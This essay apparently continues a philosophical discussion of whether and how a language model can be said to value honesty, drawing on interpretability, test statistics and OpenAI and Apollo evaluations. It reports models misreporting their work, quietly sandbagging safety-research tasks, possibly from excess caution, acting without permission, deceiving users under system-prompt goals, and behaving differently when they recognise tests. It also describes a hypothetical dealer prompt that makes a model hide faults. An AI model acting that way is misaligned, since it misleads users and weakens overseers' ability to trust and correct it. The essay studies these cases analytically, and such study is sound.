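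Researchers can also find a feature that carries information the model never uses. For example, a probe may detect honesty in activations that have no effect on the verdict. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding by Frising and Balcells that directions for the Big Five personality traits worked well for detecting a trait but less well for changing it. The test therefore requires an intervention as well as a measurement.

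### A concept of honesty and an attitude toward it

A feature could pass the whole test and still not be a value. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they amplified the feature, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Amplifying the feature made Claude's existing concept of the bridge hard to avoid, but it didn't show that Claude had valued the bridge all along.

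The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts from propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude, such as a belief or a desire, is directed at a complete proposition, which can be true or false. In his example, if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even if we know which proposition the model is representing, we still need to know whether it believes the proposition, has it as a goal, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

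The same applies to values. A feature for honesty might be active because the model is judging a lie, reading a novel about a liar, or answering a user who asked for a definition. The state account requires that the model represent honesty as valuable, and none of these activations would show that by itself.

Chalmers describes two conditions that philosophers often use to decide what an inner state represents. The first is information, so a state that regularly occurs in the presence of cats may represent cats. The second is use, or what the state goes on to cause. Probes measure information, and steering experiments test use. Both conditions are met in his example of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the position of each piece from the network's activations. When researchers altered the activations to encode a white piece in place of a black one, the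 network chose moves that suited the altered board.

Probing is much harder to apply to values. The researchers needed to know where the pieces were to train the probe, but nobody has a corresponding list of what a model really values, and if we had one, we would hardly need the probe. Chalmers says that probing works for states like belief but doesn't obviously extend to goals. Zhang, Kang and colleagues trained their probes on how relevant a text was to a value, which people can judge without knowing the model's aims.

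Some features aren't concepts. Chalmers discusses one in Claude that is active when Claude is being sycophantic. This feature looks more like a disposition or a character trait, since a person can flatter everyone he meets without thinking about flattery. The toxic persona feature may be similar. Such features are closer to valuing than concepts are in one way, because they are tied to how the model behaves. But a model can tend to give honest answers, and even have a feature for that tendency, without representing honesty as valuable.

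Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logging" system that lists a model's goals, beliefs and other attitudes as they change. Existing methods do only part of this. He also points out that attitudes can exist while inactive, as people still believe that Paris is the capital of France when they are asleep. In a network, such lasting attitudes would be in the weights, whereas steering directions describe activations, which change with every word. A feature that activates whenever the model judges a lie would therefore be evidence of a lasting value, but not the whole value.

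### Only the implementation?

Schwitzgebel could accept all these findings, since on his account it doesn't matter whether a model's responses come from one direction, ten features or an enormous table. He would say that Betley and colleagues changed a large part of GPT-4o's dispositional profile by training it on code, and that Wang and colleagues found how the change came about.

This answer is harder to give when an inner feature changes before behavior does. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. With only 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, but the models gave no misaligned answers to the 44 test prompts. Misaligned answers appeared only with a larger share of bad data. A state theorist could say that the models trained on 5% bad data had already changed in the way that matters for their values, even though their behavior didn't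 yet show it.

A dispositionalist can reply that 44 prompts cover very little of what a model would do. If the early models would have answered some other prompt worse than before, their dispositions had changed as well. If they would have answered every possible prompt as before, a dispositionalist who counts only responses to prompts would say that the mechanism had changed without changing the values. Another of Wang and colleagues' models, which they had trained to cheat on coding problems, fits the first possibility. It too had a more active toxic persona feature and a misalignment score of zero, but it was more deceptive in other tests.

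## What it takes to say that a model has or lacks a value

Suppose a developer announces that its new model values honesty. A customer may take this as a prediction about what the model will tell him, while an engineer may take it as a claim about something inside the network. The announcement means something different on each account of valuing, so evidence that supports it on one account may be irrelevant on another.

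| Account | What "this model values honesty" says | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts alone | The model judges honest conduct fitting and deceit unfitting across contexts, and would go on doing so. | Suitable verdicts in many new situations, whatever the wording | Verdicts that change with irrelevant details, or regular approval of plain deceit |
| Dispositional profile (Schwitzgebel) | The model has enough of the tendencies to act, think and feel that go with valuing honesty. | Honest conduct when a lie would pay and nobody checks, correction of its own false statements, weight given to honesty in its reasoning | The absence of many of these tendencies, or of an entire kind |
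| Real pattern (Dennett) | Describing the model as honest is a short way to predict what it does. | A description that shortens the record and also predicts new cases | A record that no such description shortens |
| State account | Something in the model represents honesty as valuable and normally produces honest conduct. | An inner feature that is active in many contexts and changes conduct when researchers alter it, with evidence that it represents honesty as good | A thorough search that finds no such state, or finds a separate cause for each kind of context |

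Only the state account requires looking inside the network. It is also the hardest to refute, because researchers who find nothing may have used poor tools. A few lies don't refute the claim that a model is disposed to be honest either, since a model can have that disposition without fitting the profile perfectly. A developer who wants this claim to be testable should therefore say beforehand how many lapses of what kind would make it withdraw the claim.

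Feelings are especially difficult because they are part of Schwitzgebel's profile, and there is no accepted way to find out whether a language model feels anything. If models feel nothing, even the most truthful of them would resemble Henrik, the dutiful but unfeeling husband. We could leave feelings out when we talk about machines, but then we would be claiming less when we say that a model "values honesty" than when we say that Marta does.

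### Which thing has the value?

The word "model" can refer to the trained network, which is the same for every customer. It can also refer to the persona the network usually presents, or to what the network does in one conversation.

A hypothetical used-car dealer builds a sales assistant on a model that normally tells people about faults. In the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the customer's first message, he tells the model that it is Rex, a salesman who never brings up problems and plays them down if a customer asks. When a buyer asks about a failing clutch, the model tells the truth in 99 of 100 conversations without the prompt and in 10 of 100 with it.

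If values belong to single conversations, most of the first hundred value honesty and most of the second hundred don't. If they belong to the persona, we need to know whether Rex is a new character or the usual assistant following orders. If they belong to the network, all 200 answers are part of one profile, and the network's rate of honesty depends on how many customers write prompts like the dealer's. The rate is 54.5% if half of all conversations use the Rex prompt, and 97.2% if one in fifty does. The network is the same in both cases, so neither figure is a good measure of its values. It is more informative to say that the network is honest unless someone instructs it not to be.

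The purpose of a role also matters. Marta's friends won't think less of her for playing a crooked car dealer in a comedy, but they will if she hides a faulty clutch from real buyers on her employer's orders, even if her badge has another name on it. Likewise, someone who asks a model for a scene with a lying salesman knows that the salesman lies, but a car dealer's customer doesn't know that the dealer's model is lying. People who attribute honesty to the assistant persona therefore can't dismiss every lie as another character's, because then no lie could count as evidence against the assistant's honesty. They need to decide in advance under which prompts the model still counts as the assistant.

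Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives an example of how much a prompt can matter. In one evaluation, GPT-5 (August 2025) was deceptive in 3% of runs when its goal was weakly worded and in 21% when it was strongly worded. With the strong goal, it typically reasoned that the goal in the system prompt overrode its default policy of honesty. A "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals, was almost always deceptive, even with the weak goal.

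A state theorist could read GPT-5's reasoning as evidence of a commitment to honesty that ranks below obedience. But a clerk who only knows that his office has an honesty rule could write the same thing when his boss tells him to ignore it. The helpful-only version's result at least suggests that training changed the network, because the prompt alone can't explain why one version deceived so much more than the other.

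Zhang and colleagues attribute what a model expresses to its weights, its prompt and its reasoning before it answers. They define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that shows in its judgments across contexts, and they place this structure mainly in the weights. On this view, the dealer's prompt would change only how the network expresses its values. But the prompt also gives Rex his aims, so one could equally say that Rex has values of his own for as long as the conversation lasts. It is hard to think of an experiment that would show which description is right.

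A buyer doesn't need such an experiment if the claim is about a specific system, such as "this assistant, with this prompt, tells customers about faults." He can check whether that is true.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a tester has settled on the assistant with its default prompt. She picks 300 contexts at random from those in which people use it, and it is honest in all of them. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

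(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

This is about 1%. A quick way to get nearly the same figure is to divide three by the number of tests.

Some failures are serious even at much lower rates. OpenAI tried GPT-5.6 Sol on real coding tasks from its own employees. In about 1 in 400 of these tasks (0.251%), the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples included making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At that rate, a tester who ran 300 independent tests would have a 47% chance of seeing no failures. She would need about 1,200 clean tests to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 0.25%.

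The tests can also easily fail to be independent. If the 300 tests consist of ten situations in 30 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to the model, the tester has in effect run ten tests, and the upper bound is about 26%.

The bound applies only to contexts like those she tested. If these make up 95% of actual use and she knows nothing about the rest, the overall failure rate could be almost 6%, because the model might fail every time in the other 5%. OpenAI attached a similar condition to its estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, or that about one in 2,100 would. It based the estimate on conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, so the estimate assumes that people use the new model in much the same way.

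OpenAI acknowledges in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The card lists tests of deception toward users, including one on coding and one with a broken search tool. A model could pass both and still write misleading job references.

Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, as Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the sampled behavior will differ from its behavior in ordinary use.

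A model's honesty in coding and search tests is stronger evidence that it will write an honest job reference if a single state produced that honesty than if separate habits did. So a developer who cites test results to reassure people about very different situations is relying on a common cause, even if the tests measured only a pattern of behavior.

### Right answers and the reasons for them

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The 300 clean tests measure performance. A model could do well on them because it had memorized similar cases or because words like "doctor" and "tax" made it cautious.

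A tester could make small changes to one case to see whether a model is responding to the truth of a statement. Suppose the model refuses to write "always punctual" in a reference for an employee who was often late. If the tester changes the employee's name and the kind of business, the model should still refuse. If she changes only the attendance record, so that he was never late, it should agree. If it still refuses, it isn't responding to whether the statement is true.

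Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, they argue that current methods can't prove competence, and that people need to establish whether a model is competent before they rely on it to decide, say, who receives an organ transplant. They also expect competence to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. That seems right, since a model that responds to the relevant facts should handle new combinations of them better.

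Researchers don't all define moral competence in the same way. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which doesn't explicitly require acting on the relevant considerations. But it too finds significant shortcomings in existing tests, and *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) warns that such tests may measure moral reasoning poorly.

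Competence in Haas and colleagues' sense is still different from valuing. Ines, the anthropologist, judges the villagers' difficult cases by the right considerations without caring about those considerations herself. A man may also value honesty deeply but be so bad at judging situations that he tells a dying patient's children about an old affair because he thinks they have a right to know. A model could likewise have either the competence or the value without the other.

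### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it reported its work to users. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model showed more deception than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

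This evidence fits the pattern account. It consists of how the model behaved in tests, how that compares with an earlier model's behavior, and whether either model met a standard. Jahn and Beck's pattern theorist similarly asks whether someone has the dispositions "to a sufficient degree". The model had also improved in one respect and fallen short in others, as we would expect of a profile with many parts. Nobody quoted in these reports claims to have found an internal state that represents honesty as worthless, or to have failed to find one that represents it as valuable.

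The word "deception" might suggest more, because we usually say someone deceives us only if they mean to mislead us. But a model could misreport its actions because it keeps poor track of them. To show intent, researchers would need something like a record of the model deciding to hide what it did. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI found such records for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In 0.25% of employees' requests related to safety research, the model's private reasoning contained an explicit decision to help less without telling the user. A state theorist can treat these decisions as evidence of an inner aim, while a pattern theorist can count them among the model's tendencies in reasoning.

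Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A model can therefore pass the bar for release and still be worse than an earlier model at one part of honesty. The release doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra values honesty and GPT-6.1 Astra didn't, because it was a business decision about differences of degree, not a yes-or-no finding about values.

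### Three inferences

OpenAI's study of GPT-6 Astra is a good reason to be careful with the common argument that a model has no values because it is inconsistent. The researchers gave the model pairs of programming tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, which made one task look like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden scoring list in the safety version and 16% in the other.

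This seemingly irrelevant change altered the model's conduct, but the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75 when the researchers left out every run in which the model's reasoning showed even a passing ethical worry. Telling the model to be cautious increased its performance loss on safety research by 50%. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, though it hasn't established the cause. If excessive caution is the cause, the inconsistency came from something rather like a value, which competed with the model's tendency to do what it said it was doing. The results count against saying that Astra values honesty toward its users, but not against saying that it has some values.

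The argument is stronger when a model's answers change with details that couldn't matter to anyone, such as the order of the options. If this happens in most situations involving honesty, the answers form no pattern that a pattern theorist could identify with valuing honesty. A state theorist could still suppose that the model has the value but can't access it, but would have no evidence for this.

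A model that only predicts text could still have values on either account, though others argue that it can't. The pattern account identifies values by what an agent is disposed to do, however the agent does it. The state account also allows for this, because training in prediction can produce inner representations that guide a system's output. The network that learned to predict Othello moves, for example, came to represent the board. And if Leibo and colleagues are right that people also decide by completing patterns, the argument against models would imply that people have no values either.

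"Only" is also misleading about current assistants, because developers train them further with rewards. The network still computes probabilities for the next piece of text, but those probabilities now reflect what earned rewards as well as what people wrote.

A more careful version of the argument is that a model's honest answers come from its knowledge of how honest people talk, knowledge that Ines could also have. That may be true of a particular model. But it is a claim about what produces the model's answers, and the fact that the model predicts text is not enough to establish it.

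The last argument is that a model has values because it is consistent. This is good reasoning only if regular verdicts are all there is to valuing, and Block's machine and Ines both count against that view. Consistency also leaves open which value the model has. Suppose a coding assistant admits its mistakes in 300 tests that log everything it does. The results fit an assistant that values honesty, but also one that avoids being caught. The tester could run another thousand logged tests without telling these apart, but a few tests without a log might distinguish them if the assistant believed there was no log.

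### What the claim is for

Jahn and Beck, like Schwitzgebel, think the choice between the accounts depends on what we want to use the concept for. They also leave open pluralism, the view that each account is correct in different settings. For a language model, at least three uses of the concept are worth separating, because they require different evidence.

Someone who wants to predict a model's behavior mostly needs to know its pattern of judgment. The dealer's customer wants to know whether Rex will tell him about the clutch, and he could predict that better from a record of Rex's conversations with other customers than from a map of the network. He would need to know more about causes if the dealer changed the prompt or updated the model, because Rex might then behave differently than it did in past conversations.

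To repair a model, engineers need to know what produced the behavior. OpenAI's researchers found that Astra's gap between safety research and other work grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. One of the graders that assign those rewards gave relatively favorable scores for quietly doing less. The researchers also found that subtracting the changes one training dataset had made to the weights closed the gap, although they couldn't show that either the grader or the dataset had caused it. A pattern theorist can investigate these inner causes and their history too, since nothing about them requires that the weights represent caution as valuable.

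Engineers can also try to change the pattern directly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the model's problems and to reward the right behavior through reinforcement learning. Rewards can work without anyone knowing the cause, but they can also teach a model to write reports that satisfy the grader, much as Piotr fills out his tax forms accurately only as long as he expects an audit.

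Holding someone responsible is harder, because it isn't obvious that blaming a model makes sense. Haas and colleagues say that one reason to assess competence is to justify moral attributions, since a model deserves little credit for a right answer it gave for the wrong reasons. Blame also depends on the bearer. If Rex lies because the dealer told him to, most of the blame belongs to the dealer, although we may also ask why the developer sold a model that would obey him.

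The pattern account has an advantage for this purpose because it leaves developers fewer excuses. On that account, a developer can't defend its model by saying that it values honesty deep down and merely gets carried away. Transformer reports that OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's objectionable actions to overeagerness and to reading users' instructions too permissively. That may well be correct, but on the pattern account, a model that often does what its users would object to respects their wishes less, whatever the explanation.

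Choosing an account in this way raises Jahn and Beck's difficulty that our purposes depend on what we value. A company that says it values accountability might adopt the pattern account for its models for that reason. If it then applied the account to itself, it might notice that it publishes its successes promptly but its failures only when journalists ask. On the pattern account, it would not value accountability, so it would lose its reason for adopting the account, like the woman who thought she valued self-examination. On the state account, its managers could still say that they value accountability but have been too busy to act on it.

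The difficulty is real for the company but less serious for many of the people who use its models. The accounts disagree about people like Barak, but they usually agree about someone who has the full profile. The man buying a car, for example, worries about the clutch, asks about it twice and would walk away if he heard it was failing. On either account he values getting a true answer, so he can choose the account that helps him get one.
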